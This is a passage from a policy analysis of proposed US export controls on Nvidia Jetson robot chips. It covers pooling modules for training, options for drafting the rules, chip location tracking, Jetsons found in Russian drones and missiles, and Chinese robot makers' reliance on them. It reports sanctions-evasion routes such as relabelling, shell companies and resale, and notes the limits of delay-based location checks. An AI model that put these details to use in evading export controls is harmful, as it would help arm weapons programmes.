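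Robot chips are also easy to stockpile. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials defended the short notice they gave in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers build up stocks. IFP reports that Huawei later did this with high-bandwidth memory, buying a year's supply after the plan to control it leaked nearly six months early. The Jetson proposal has been public since 30 November, and at the volume price a robot maker can buy 10,000 Orin NX modules for about $6 million.

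### Could a pool of robot modules replace training chips?

Because 3A090 applies to each chip separately, a company that could not buy training chips might try to link large numbers of robot modules instead. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a T5000 has a TPP of 4,140, so by TPP alone, about 38,200 T5000s match 10,000 H100s. The modules would cost about $115 million at $2,999 each, or $134 million as developer kits, which come with a board and a fan.

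The table compares the T5000 and the H100 on properties that TPP does not measure. The T5000 figures come from NVIDIA's January 2026 data sheet. The H100 is the 80-gigabyte version, installed eight to a server.

| | 10,000 H100s | 38,200 T5000s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined TPP | 158 million | 158 million |
| Memory | 800 TB | 4,890 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 33,500 TB/s | 10,400 TB/s |
| Fastest link per chip, both directions | 900 GB/s | 25 GB/s |
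| Maximum power | 7 MW | 5 MW |
| Separate computers | 1,250 | 38,200 |

Power is not an obstacle. The modules draw less than the H100s, although boards, fans and network switches would offset some of the difference. The slow links are a much bigger problem.

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is to give each chip a copy of the model and different examples to work on. After each step, the chips exchange their corrections to the weights and average them. A model with 7 billion weights is about the largest that one T5000 can hold during training. Its corrections take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and with the usual method of averaging, each T5000 sends about twice that. Sending this much data through the T5000's four 25-gigabit network ports takes 2.2 seconds.

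If each module achieved 100 trillion operations a second, 750 modules would do the arithmetic for a typical step of 4 million tokens in about 2.2 seconds, about as long as the exchange of corrections takes. Adding modules shortens the arithmetic but not the exchange. With all 38,200 modules, the arithmetic would take less than 0.05 seconds, and the modules would be idle about 98% of the time. Developers can exchange corrections less often or use more examples per step, but beyond a point this makes training less effective. The H100s lose much less time because the eight in each server combine their corrections over fast links before sending the result across the slower network.

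Leading models have far more than 7 billion weights, so each copy would have to be split across many modules, which would exchange data throughout every step. Faster networking would help somewhat. The IGX T7000, a board NVIDIA sells for industrial machines, has as many graphics cores and as much memory as the T5000, plus a 400-gigabit network adapter that could cut the 2.2-second exchange to about 0.6 seconds at best.

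A pool of modules would be better at inference than at training, because each module can run a model without waiting for the others. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits fits on one T5000, which can read it from memory 3.9 times a second, compared with 48 times for an H100. The whole pool would complete about 31% as many reads per second as the 10,000 H100s. The gap in total output would be smaller, because each read can produce a token for several users and the T5000's larger memory has room for more of them. But each user would get fewer than four tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. Models that use only a few billion of their weights for each token would run much faster.

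IFP argues that inference chips now help to develop leading models too, by generating training examples and running the trial and error of reinforcement learning. A pool that was good only for inference would therefore still have some value, but it would be an odd purchase. At IFP's prices, the T5000 offers seven times the TPP per dollar of an H20, but the H20 offers 3.6 times the memory bandwidth per dollar. Gaming cards are also a better buy if the model fits in their memory. Nvidia's RTX 5070, launched at $549, has only 12 gigabytes of memory but a memory bandwidth of 672 gigabytes a second. The pool makes no sense for buyers who can get the latest data-centre chips. The server maker GIGABYTE lists a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin processors with a memory bandwidth of 1,580 terabytes a second, so seven racks exceed the entire pool.

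US law already restricts such a pool. Exporters need a licence for many chips that they know will go into a Chinese supercomputer. According to IFP, the rule covers chips classified under 3A991, 4A994 and 5A992, the most likely classifications for Jetson. The export rules define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The 38,200 modules could do about 307 quadrillion using only their ordinary graphics cores. But the rule is weak because it applies only when the exporter knows how the chips will be used. An order for 38,000 robot modules is less suspicious than one for 38,000 data-centre chips, because a car maker could have a good reason to buy that many modules.

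Pooling is therefore a poor reason to control robot chips.

### What different rules would cover

Many consumer products contain processors as fast as a Jetson. The table converts makers' published figures to TPP, halving those that assume sparse models. The phone and laptop scores count only the dedicated AI processor, so the full legal scores would be higher.

| Product | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
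|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 268 | 102 GB/s |
| iPhone 15 Pro (2023) | 280 | About 50 GB/s |
| Laptop at Microsoft's "Copilot+" minimum | 320 | Typically 120–135 GB/s |
| Jetson Orin NX | 628 | 102 GB/s |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 32 GB | 800 | 205 GB/s |
| Nvidia Drive Orin car computer | 1,016 | 205 GB/s |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 1,100 | 205 GB/s |
| RTX 5060 gaming card | 1,228 | 448 GB/s |
| Jetson T3000 | 1,730 | 273 GB/s |
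| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2,400 | 576 GB/s |
| Jetson T4000 | 2,400 | 273 GB/s |
| Gaming laptop with RTX 5090 | 3,650 | 896 GB/s |
| Jetson T5000 | 4,140 | 273 GB/s |

**Dropping the data-centre test** would bring the T5000 and T4000 under the controls, and probably the T3000. It would also cover the PlayStation 5 Pro's chip, the fastest gaming laptops, mid-range gaming cards and the version of Thor that Nvidia sells to car makers. Factories in China assemble many of the consoles, so AMD, which designs their chip, would need a licence to send it there. An exporter would need to know a chip's TPP and silicon area, which only the designer can easily supply.

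BIS could exempt chips for games and cars, or replace the data-centre test with one for chips "designed or marketed for robots". Exporters would then have to judge what a chip is for, and sellers could change their marketing to avoid the rule. Nvidia already promotes Jetson for shops and traffic systems as well as robots.

Lowering the TPP limit to 1,000 would cover the 64-gigabyte AGX Orin but not the 32-gigabyte version, which scores 800. NVIDIA says UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoids, and other companies have cut their software's memory use enough to switch from the larger version to the smaller. The same limit would also cover entry-level gaming cards and many car computers. A limit of 250 would cover the Orin Nano, but also recent iPhones and most new laptops. Chinese factories assemble a large share of the world's phones and laptops, so BIS could hardly require a licence for their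 chips.

An exporter can easily look up a chip's TPP once the designer has published it, but TPP is a bad guide to how well the chip runs a robot. Nvidia says the T3000 runs language and robot models about as fast as the T5000, though the T3000 has less than half the advertised performance. This is probably because both chips read their memory at 273 gigabytes a second.

In 2025, IFP proposed a memory-bandwidth limit for inference chips, with the H20 in mind. Exporters could apply it easily because every data sheet lists bandwidth. A limit of 250 gigabytes a second would cover three of the four Thor modules in Nvidia's range and perhaps the T2000. But it would also cover nearly all gaming hardware, because graphics needs fast memory. A limit of 100 gigabytes a second would cover all current Jetsons and most new laptops, but not phones. IFP's alternative, a control on data-centre chips packaged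 with high-bandwidth memory, would not cover any Jetsons.

**A named-product list.** BIS could list Jetson modules by name. This is the only product rule here that could cover the whole Jetson range without also covering phones, laptops and consoles, and an exporter would need to know only the part number. EconoTimes names product families and gives no performance limit, which is slight evidence that officials are considering such a list. BIS could act quickly by writing to Nvidia, as it did for the H20, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. To bind distributors abroad, BIS would have to write to them too or publish the list.

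A list of products also goes out of date. Nvidia announced two new Jetson modules, the T3000 and T2000, in July 2026 and the Orin Nano 2 in August. A list can also miss near-identical products. Nvidia's IGX T5000 has the same number of cores and the same memory as the Jetson T5000, but a list that named only the Jetson wouldn't cover it. Listing the silicon instead of the module would cover both, but it would also cover cars that use the same silicon. And if the list named only Nvidia's products, Chinese buyers could switch to AMD or Qualcomm, so the rule would penalise Nvidia more than it restricted those buyers' access to capable chips.

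BIS could add a licence exception for civil buyers to any of these rules, so that ordinary robot makers could keep buying. The exporter would have to know who the buyer is, what the modules are for and, if the buyer resells them, who gets them next. The US once had a broad exception like this, called CIV, for many controlled goods sold to civil buyers in China. BIS withdrew it in 2020, partly because it could no longer reliably tell civil buyers from military ones. An exception would work best for large, well-known manufacturers. If a university wants only five modules, the seller might decide that the paperwork would cost more than the sale is worth. One commenter on the 2022 controls warned that smaller exporters who do not understand a complex rule "over-comply" and refuse lawful business.

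**Stricter end-user checks** would need no new performance limit. They could apply to any product, but sellers would check robot chips and leave phones alone. A very low threshold can work if it applies only to known military uses. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026) refers to special licence requirements for microprocessors that do at least 5 billion operations a second, a hundredth of what the 2019 Jetson Nano can do. Almost every phone exceeds that, but the requirement causes little disruption because it concerns military uses and users.

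The exporter's knowledge is again the weak point. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to investigate. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the seller has to drop the sale or consult BIS. BIS could add red flags for robot chips, such as a trading company that orders hundreds of bare modules and will not say what machine they are for. It could also exempt small orders to spare sellers work, but buyers would then split large ones. Tang and Tran describe the same problem with rented computing, where the limit has to be about ten times lower if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters.

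To control exports of finished robots, BIS would have to define a robot, and a loose definition would include vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars. The exporter would need to know what the machine does and which chip is inside. The rule would mainly affect American and allied companies that sell robots to China, since Chinese robot makers buy modules and build their own machines. It could still usefully supplement a control on modules, because the T5000 plugs into its robot through a connector, so anyone who buys the robot can take the module out and use it elsewhere.

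If the US decides to control robot chips, a published list that includes rival products, combined with better checks on buyers, would do the least damage to other trade.

### Tracking a chip that is usually offline

Nvidia made its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, for data centres. The software estimates a processor's location from data the server reports and from how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Its official purpose is to help large cloud companies manage their processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Customers run the software themselves and can use it to show BIS auditors where their chips are. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites after delivery.

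Location checks based on delay rely on the maximum speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its response with a secret key so that another chip can't respond in its place. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't pass for one in Singapore.

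A robot's wireless connection makes the check much less precise. On the figures Jiang and colleagues used, a round trip over 5G adds about 20 milliseconds, which increases the possible distance by 2,000 kilometres. The check could show only that a robot in Bangkok was somewhere in a circle that also includes Shenzhen.

Many robots are rarely online. Tang and Tran value rough location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate, such as those that "go dark". This makes sense in a data centre, where an idle processor costs its owner money. But robots go dark whenever someone switches them off, stores them or sends them into a mine, so investigators would face thousands of false alarms. Tang and Tran also found that Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on Blackwell chips, which include Thor but not the older Orin.

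Some of the system could carry over to robot chips. Nvidia could record which buyer received each module and require the buyer to activate it online once, before installing it. Investigators who found a module in a weapon could then trace its first owner, but the activation record wouldn't show who had it afterward. Nvidia could check again when the buyer downloads software updates, although a weapon maker can skip updates or copy one download to many machines.

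A stricter system would shut a module down unless it renewed its permission online every few months. This wouldn't stop a drone that someone builds and uses within weeks, but it could disable a robot on a ship or in a remote mine that was offline when its permission expired. A robot that stops without warning can also hurt someone. Nvidia would object too, having said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit such features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

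IFP suggests lighter export rules for chips that can report their location. BIS could similarly offer steady supplies to robot factories that register each module against a robot's serial number and accept inspections. This might work for a company that builds thousands of robots in one place, if Beijing let the inspectors in, but it would not stop customers from unplugging the module later.

### Thermal cameras and gyroscopes

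The US has long controlled other small parts that go into both civil products and weapons. Thermal cameras, which detect heat, help firefighters find people and soldiers aim at night. US rules control the better cameras and a chip inside them that reads out the sensor's signals. The rules also cover some military goods made abroad that contain American thermal-imaging parts. These controls are a precedent for controlling a chip because of the machine it ends up in.

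Thermal cameras that take no more than nine pictures a second face lighter rules, and manufacturers sell slowed-down versions for export. Nine pictures a second is enough to find a leak in a roof, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels more than two metres between pictures, which makes a moving target hard to hit. The limit separates civil from military needs fairly well, and any exporter can check whether a camera meets it. There is little public evidence on how many weapons the limit has prevented. Chinese companies such as Guide Infrared now make thermal sensors in volume, so American rules no longer determine who can have one.

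A performance limit works when the products it targets perform better than consumer ones, as is the case with gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A missile without satellite navigation relies on gyroscopes to keep its course, and small errors add up over a long flight. US rules therefore control gyroscopes by how much they drift, with one limit at half a degree an hour. Phone gyroscopes drift far more than that, so BIS can restrict the precise ones without affecting phones. But a TPP limit low enough to cover the Orin Nano would also cover a 2023 iPhone, which scores higher.

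## Robot chips in Russian weapons: the record of a ban already in force

The US and its allies have barred exports of most computing hardware to Russia since 2022, so Russia is the nearest thing to a test of the rules US officials are considering for China. Investigators in Ukraine have since found Jetson modules in at least four types of Russian weapon. Some modules clearly get past the ban, but it is much harder to tell how many do, or how many Russia would use if it could order them freely.

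### What the rules forbid

In 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce began requiring licences to send Russia anything in categories 3 to 9 of its control list, which include electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. The requirement now covers the whole list. According to eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, it applies to both civilian and military buyers, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security refuses applications by default.

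These rules are far stricter than those for China. The distributor Arrow's product page, *NVIDIA® Jetson Orin™ NX 16GB*, lists the module under entry 5A992.c. An ordinary company in Shenzhen can therefore buy it without a licence, while a similar company in Moscow would need one and almost certainly wouldn't get it. A narrow exception still allows some 5A992.c products to go to civilian businesses in Russia that belong to companies from the US or close partner countries.

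The rule also covers resales. A Hong Kong dealer can lawfully buy an Orin NX, but needs a US licence to send it on to Russia. For many foreign-made goods shipped from countries with similar controls, such as EU members, the US leaves enforcement to those countries' own laws.

The US, the EU, Japan and the UK also share a list of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) names 50 types of goods by customs code, the number that traders enter on shipping declarations, and sorts them into tiers. Processors sold as loose chips are in Tier 1, the most sensitive. Arrow lists the Orin NX module under code 8471.50, for computer processing units. That code is in Tier 3.A because such goods have a broader range of suppliers. A processor can therefore drop two tiers once a manufacturer mounts it on a module.

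Exporters, banks and shippers use the list to decide which orders to examine closely, and they examine the top tiers hardest. The list doesn't ban anything by itself. According to the freight company Mohawk Global, BIS has urged companies to ask buyers for a signed statement of what the goods are for, but only for nine codes, which don't include 8471.50. The law doesn't require these statements.

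### The modules investigators identified

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) published a list of the components in the V2U, a small propeller-driven attack drone. Its computer was a Jetson Orin module on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. HUR called the board an A203, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), but *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) calls it an A603. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the armed forces, also inspected recovered V2Us.

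**MS001.** Later that month HUR examined a new version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that it contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin. The entry in HUR's public database of weapon parts, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the Jetson as an Orin Nano developer kit. A US rule that covered bare modules but exempted developer kits would not have covered the computer in this drone.

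On 12 August 2026 HUR announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions*, 2026). *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) matches the part's marking, TE980M-A1, to the 16-gigabyte Orin NX. HUR's database dates the part's manufacture to March 2025, three years into the ban, according to Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*.

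Russia tested a new version of its Molniya drone over the city of Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026, and Ukrainian specialists found Jetson Orin computers in the guidance systems. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) summarises their analysis and a New York Times investigation. One of the drones struck a petrol station on 6 July and killed three people.

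All the examiners are Ukrainian, and HUR uses its finds to argue for tougher sanctions. But it publishes photographs of the parts, and outsiders can compare the markings with Nvidia's product codes, so there is little reason to doubt that the modules are real. Claims about what the modules do deserve more caution.

### What the modules are thought to do

| Weapon | Inferred function | Basis for the inference |
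|---|---|---|
| V2U | Finding its way by camera; searching for and choosing targets | Other parts on board; accounts of strikes |
| MS001 Shahed | Recognising targets and steering the final approach | Other parts on board |
| S-71M missile | Some use of AI | The module itself |
| Molniya | Choosing an object to hit within an area set by the operators | Software and images read from the module |

The V2U carries a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive and a downward-pointing laser sensor. HUR suggested that the drone compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, which would let it navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. That inference is reasonable because a drone that only followed an operator's commands would hardly need so much storage.

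The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. Beskrestnov described seven of them forming a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at vehicles and a market. He believed they used the colours painted on one another's wings to stay in formation. Long War Journal noted that HUR did not address whether V2Us can act as a swarm.

Ukrainian officials have claimed more about the MS001 than HUR's examination supports. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov called it a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, which describes HUR's analysis, says only that the module "is believed to" allow target recognition and guidance in the final approach, and that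 the use of AI to change course around air defences is unconfirmed. The drone also had a radio modem and equipment for sending digital video, so an operator may have handled some of these tasks. HUR says only that the module in the missile "may indicate" some use of AI.

The Molniya provides much better evidence because its makers had not encrypted the module. Specialists could read the software and the stored terrain images, and found that the program had been trained to recognise certain kinds of object, including petrol station equipment. They concluded that the drone's software had selected the target, probably propane tanks, within an area chosen by the operators. YAC News' *Nvidia chips and Israeli technology reach Russian weapons via China* (2026) reports, citing Ukrainian air defence officials, that the drone flew in a group of about six that emitted no radio signals. The lack of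 signals fits the specialists' conclusion, since an operator who receives no picture cannot pick out a tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

Even the Molniya evidence doesn't show that the weapon needed a Jetson. Following a chosen target takes a tiny fraction of an Orin's computing power. Searching for targets takes more, but other chips could probably do it.

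### How the modules reach Russia

Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales to the country in 2022. It released the Orin NX a year later, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, so Russia cannot have stockpiled the missile's module before the ban.

Nvidia responded to the finds by saying that Jetson Orin is a consumer product that is unavailable in Russia and not designed for military use, YAC News reported. The company said that many resellers sell used Jetsons and it cannot track a product after selling it, but it will act if it finds a customer breaking US export rules.

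The used-goods explanation is possible but not very convincing for the missile. The missile's module was at most 17 months old when HUR announced the find. In that time, somebody would have had to buy it, use it, resell it and get it to Russia, where engineers would have had to build it into a missile that then flew. It would have been easier for a dealer to send new stock straight to Russia. Nvidia is right that it didn't design the module for weapons, though its developer blog recommends the Orin NX for drones.

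According to TechSpot, dealers usually smuggle Nvidia hardware by relabeling it as consumer gadgets and forwarding it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey. TechSpot is describing Nvidia products in general and doesn't trace the modules in any of the four weapons to a particular dealer.

The Leetop board is the best physical clue to a route through China. Leetop and similar companies make carrier boards, which give a bare module its power supply and sockets. They can lawfully buy Jetsons, mount them on their boards and sell the computers in China. Nobody breaks the law until someone sends one to Russia, perhaps several sales later. But companies also sell carrier boards without modules, so the V2U's maker may have bought the two parts separately. Nothing in HUR's findings shows that Leetop knew where its board was going.

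HUR named three important suppliers of V2U parts: the Russian company Khimevraziya and the Chinese companies Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology (Kohanets, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). It didn't say that any of them supplied the Jetson. Most of the drone's other parts are Chinese, including its motor, satellite receiver and storage drive, so its builders already had Chinese dealers who could have added a Jetson module to an order. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) concluded that Russian developers increasingly depend on Chinese components to put AI into drones.

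Some modules may never have left China before they were diverted. In *Jetson Orin Nano 8GB Country of Origin*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user quotes the company's product information, which gives the module's origin as China or the US. Another thread, *Jetson AGX Orin 64GB Developer Kit Country of Origin (COO)*, gives China as the origin of the AGX Orin kit. American customs officers could not stop a module that went from a Chinese factory to a Chinese dealer and then to Russia.

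The research group C4ADS used Russian customs records to identify at least 30 shipments of Israeli-made chipmaking equipment to Russia in the 17 months after the invasion, according to YAC News. Chipmaking machines are easier to trace than Jetsons because they are large and few companies make them. A Jetson shares its customs code, 8471.50, with many ordinary computers, so investigators can learn almost nothing about Jetsons from the total for that code. They would need the written description of each shipment, which smugglers falsify.

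HUR names no supplier in its database entry for the MS001's developer kit and asks readers for information about the supply chain. For that drone, at least, the public record doesn't trace the kit beyond Nvidia.

### What is known about volumes, delays and prices

To measure the ban's effect, a researcher would compare Russian purchases before and after 2022 with purchases of the same goods by countries not under sanctions. Otherwise, a weak economy might explain a fall in sales, and a worldwide shortage might explain a rise in price. The available figures for Nvidia hardware allow only rough estimates.

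US investigators estimate that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through unofficial channels in 2023, according to TechSpot, which doesn't identify the investigators or explain their method. That would buy about 28,000 Jetson Orin NX modules at launch prices, or fewer than 1,400 H20 data-centre chips at about $12,300 each. The estimate covers all Nvidia products, so the number of Jetsons could be anywhere from near zero to 28,000, or higher if buyers chose cheaper modules. Without a comparable figure for 2021, there is no way to tell from this estimate how much trade the ban prevented.

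Beskrestnov said in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day. If that rate lasted a year and each drone carried one module, Russia would need about 11,000 to 18,000 modules, costing between $3 million and $11 million at the launch prices of the Orin Nano and Orin NX. This estimate is generous because it treats one observer's peak figure as an annual average. Even so, a large drone programme needs few enough modules for smugglers to supply, and the cost is trivial for a state at war.

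Dates on recovered parts set an upper limit on how long smuggling takes. The S-71M's module went from factory to wreckage in no more than 17 months, including the time to build and fire the missile. A Geran-4 drone that came down in the Kyiv region contained other American chips made in March 2026, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), published that November. Those chips took at most eight months. The ban may delay Russian manufacturers by weeks or months, but these parts didn't arrive years late.

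Smugglers charge for their risk, and their markup matters much more for cheap weapons than for expensive ones. If a Russian buyer paid three times the launch price of an Orin NX, or about $1,200 extra, that would add 2.4% to the cost of a $50,000 weapon and 60% to the cost of a $2,000 one. A ban that works by raising prices would therefore do most to discourage armies from putting good chips in their cheapest drones, and would hardly affect their use in cruise missiles.

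### Did the ban fail?

Critics of export controls can point out that the modules keep reaching Russia and are being used in newer and more varied weapons. The finds in the V2U, MS001, S-71M and Molniya all became public within about 14 months. The problem extends far beyond Nvidia. By early August 2026, HUR had catalogued 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to YAC News.

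Earlier versions of the drone processed signals with Chinese chips, but the MS001 used an American chip from Xilinx, a brand owned by AMD. Litnarovych reports that 65 of the MS001's 97 foreign parts came from the US. HUR thinks its components probably came from Iran, which is also under US sanctions. Whoever chose the parts could have stayed with a Chinese chip but switched to an American one, so they evidently thought the better chip was worth the trouble and expense of getting round two sets of sanctions.

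Supporters of controls can answer that the ban should be judged against what would happen if Russia could order from Nvidia directly. Russian factories would then get bulk prices, guaranteed deliveries and technical support, and might put a Jetson in every drone. Instead they depend on middlemen and small parcels. The developer kit in the MS001 is weak evidence of this, because a manufacturer with a steady supply would normally order bare modules and design its own board, though the kit could equally mean that the drone was an early test version. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine also says that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components with its own, so better enforcement could deprive it of parts it needs.

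They can also blame the leaks on weak enforcement. According to YAC News, a little-known outlet openly hostile to the Trump administration, the Commerce Department has fined six companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia since January 2025. That is about a third of the value of the Nvidia hardware thought to have reached Russia in 2023 alone. The outlet also reported on 24 November 2026 that the department had added no company to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. It said Megaspeed had been left off, but 박 reported that the department listed the company on 23 November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) again delays the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, which leaves that loophole open.

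Stricter enforcement sometimes works. On 25 November 2026 the EU tightened export limits on 15 more organisations linked to Russia's arms industry. It also removed one from its list, because that organisation had stopped the conduct that got it listed and given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia (The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026). This shows that a trader can decide that Russian business isn't worth the penalty, though one case is little evidence of how often that happens.

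The most important argument for the Jetson proposal is that modules reach Russia despite the ban because sales to China are open. Chinese dealers can legally buy any number of modules, so a Russian buyer only has to find one willing to break the resale rules. If the US controlled sales to China too, Russian and Chinese buyers would have to compete for a much smaller supply of smuggled modules, and prices would probably rise for both.

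This argument is plausible, but its main evidence is the Leetop board and general accounts of smuggling. TechSpot also lists routes through Singapore and Turkey, where a rule on China would not stop sales. Even a small part of the remaining trade could supply the 11,000 to 18,000 modules a year that the V2U estimate implies. Controls on China would more likely raise the price Russia pays for modules than cut off its supply.

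The finds cannot settle the dispute, because investigators choose weapons that are new or unusual, and a Jetson in one MS001 doesn't show how many Shaheds carry one. A better test would be to open a random sample of downed drones every few months and record which computer each one used. A falling share of Jetsons would suggest that the ban was working, or that Russia had found a substitute it liked better. Researchers would also have to compare how often drones with and without a Jetson hit their targets, because a ban does little military good if the replacement works as well.

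### How far the Russian case applies to China

Russia has to import both the Jetson and its most likely replacement. China makes its own robot chips, so a Chinese weapons designer who lost access to the Jetson could buy from a domestic supplier. Even a perfectly enforced ban might therefore hinder Chinese weapons less than Russian ones.

A ban on chip exports to China could be easier to enforce in some ways than the ban on Russia. The ban on Russia depends partly on China, a large neighbour that does not take part in it. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has implied that China limited drone sales to Ukraine and Europe but not to Russia. Smugglers supplying China would have to work mostly through smaller countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which have more to lose from a dispute with the United States.

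But if the forum threads are right that Nvidia has some Jetsons assembled in China, a ban on China would have to deal with modules that a Chinese buyer could get without any shipment crossing a border. US rules can cover transfers within a country, but American inspectors cannot search Chinese warehouses without Beijing's consent. Nvidia would probably have to move that assembly elsewhere or account for every module that leaves the factory.

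Russia's known use of the modules is military and fairly small, which makes it easier for smugglers to supply. China also has a large civilian robot industry, which smugglers would struggle to supply. The Russian record is therefore good evidence that a ban would not keep Jetsons out of Chinese weapons, but it is of little help in predicting whether a ban would slow Chinese robot makers.

The Russian record also weakens the case for relying on user controls. Sellers only have to refuse all sales to Russia, and modules still end up in missiles. A Chinese weapons maker can buy from a civilian dealer in the same city, without crossing a border or falsifying a customs form.

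## Whether Chinese robot makers could do without American chips

Chinese robot makers depend on Nvidia's Jetson more for AI than for walking. Several of their best-known robots balance using a separate processor, which is Chinese in at least one case, and carry a Jetson so that customers can run their own AI models. Chinese chips match most of the Orin range in their published specifications. Thor would be harder to replace, and so would the software that developers have written for Nvidia's chips.

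### Which robots carry a Jetson

Unitree matters most here because of its size, with about 32% of the world market for humanoids in 2025 and 70% of the market for four-legged robots, according to TrendForce. The Edu version of its mid-sized humanoid, the G1, has two computers. Weston Robot lists a control computer that customers cannot access and a Jetson Orin NX on which they can run their own programs. Unitree reserves the control computer for its motion software. A user's notes, zeulewan's *Hardware*, identify the control chip as the RK3588, a chip from the Chinese company Rockchip that is also used in tablets and hobbyist boards.

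The Jetson contributes little to walking in the R1, a cheaper Unitree humanoid. According to the retailer Scan, all three versions have an eight-core processor and a top speed of 3 metres a second, but only the Edu version adds a Jetson Orin NX.

By a rough calculation, a modest chip is enough for balance control. Figure's balance controller has 10 million weights and runs 1,000 times a second. At two operations per weight, it needs about 0.02 trillion operations a second. The RK3588's AI unit is rated at about 6 trillion, so a controller of that size would use well under 1% of its rated capacity.

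AgiBot, another large Chinese humanoid maker, separates the two jobs in the same way. Its X2 Ultra has one computer for motion, one for interaction and an Orin NX for developers, according to AgiBot's *1.3 On-board Computer*. For safety reasons, the company forbids customers to run their own programs on the motion computer.

| Robot | Motion control | Computer for AI or customers' programs |
|---|---|---|
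| Unitree G1 Edu | Rockchip RK3588 | Jetson Orin NX |
| Unitree R1 Air and Standard | Eight-core processor | None |
| Unitree R1 Edu | Eight-core processor | Jetson Orin NX |
| AgiBot X2 Ultra | Separate computer | Jetson Orin NX |
| Lenovo Daystar GS | Jetson Orin NX and eight-core Arm processor | Small PC with an Intel-type processor |

Lenovo's Daystar, a walking robot, is the exception in the table. According to Lenovo's *FAQ*, its computer for operation and control contains an Orin NX and an Arm processor whose description matches the RK3588. A second computer, for perception, is a small PC of a kind that normally has an Intel chip. Without Jetson, Lenovo would have to redesign the control computer and would still depend on an American supplier for the perception computer.

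The Jetson is also more than an optional extra in humanoids that have to do a job. UBTech builds humanoids for factories and runs their AI on the Jetson AGX Orin. A factory robot that cannot recognise parts is useless, even if it walks well. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, about a fifth of Unitree's humanoid sales. A ban may therefore do more harm to the companies closest to putting humanoids to work than to Unitree, which sells the most.

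Drone makers are harder to assess because they publish less about their electronics. DJI, the largest, has long sold a separate onboard computer called Manifold to customers who want to write their own programs, and one 2019 version used a Jetson. DJI's ordinary drones fly without a Manifold. Small companies that build drones for inspection or research are more likely to rely on Jetson, since they cannot afford to design their own computer.

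### What Unitree's listing documents show

Unitree applied in March 2026 to sell shares in Shanghai, so it had to describe its suppliers. The May version of its prospectus, 宇树科技's *招股说明书* (2026), is the best public evidence of how much a Chinese robot maker depends on imports. Imported materials bought through Chinese agents make up about 20% of Unitree's material purchases. The company warns investors that tighter US export controls could disrupt those purchases and its technical cooperation with other companies.

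Twenty percent of Unitree's 2025 purchases of RMB 794 million is about RMB 159 million, or $22 million. Unitree doesn't say how much of that it spent on computers. Kharon, which researches sanctions and supply chains, tried to find out from the suppliers Unitree named. One of them, Beijing Plink AI Technology, provides "certain international-brand" modules and development boards. The only such brand in Plink's related online listings is Nvidia's Jetson. This is strong evidence that Plink supplies Unitree with Jetson modules, particularly since Unitree's own manuals list the Orin NX, which is one of them.

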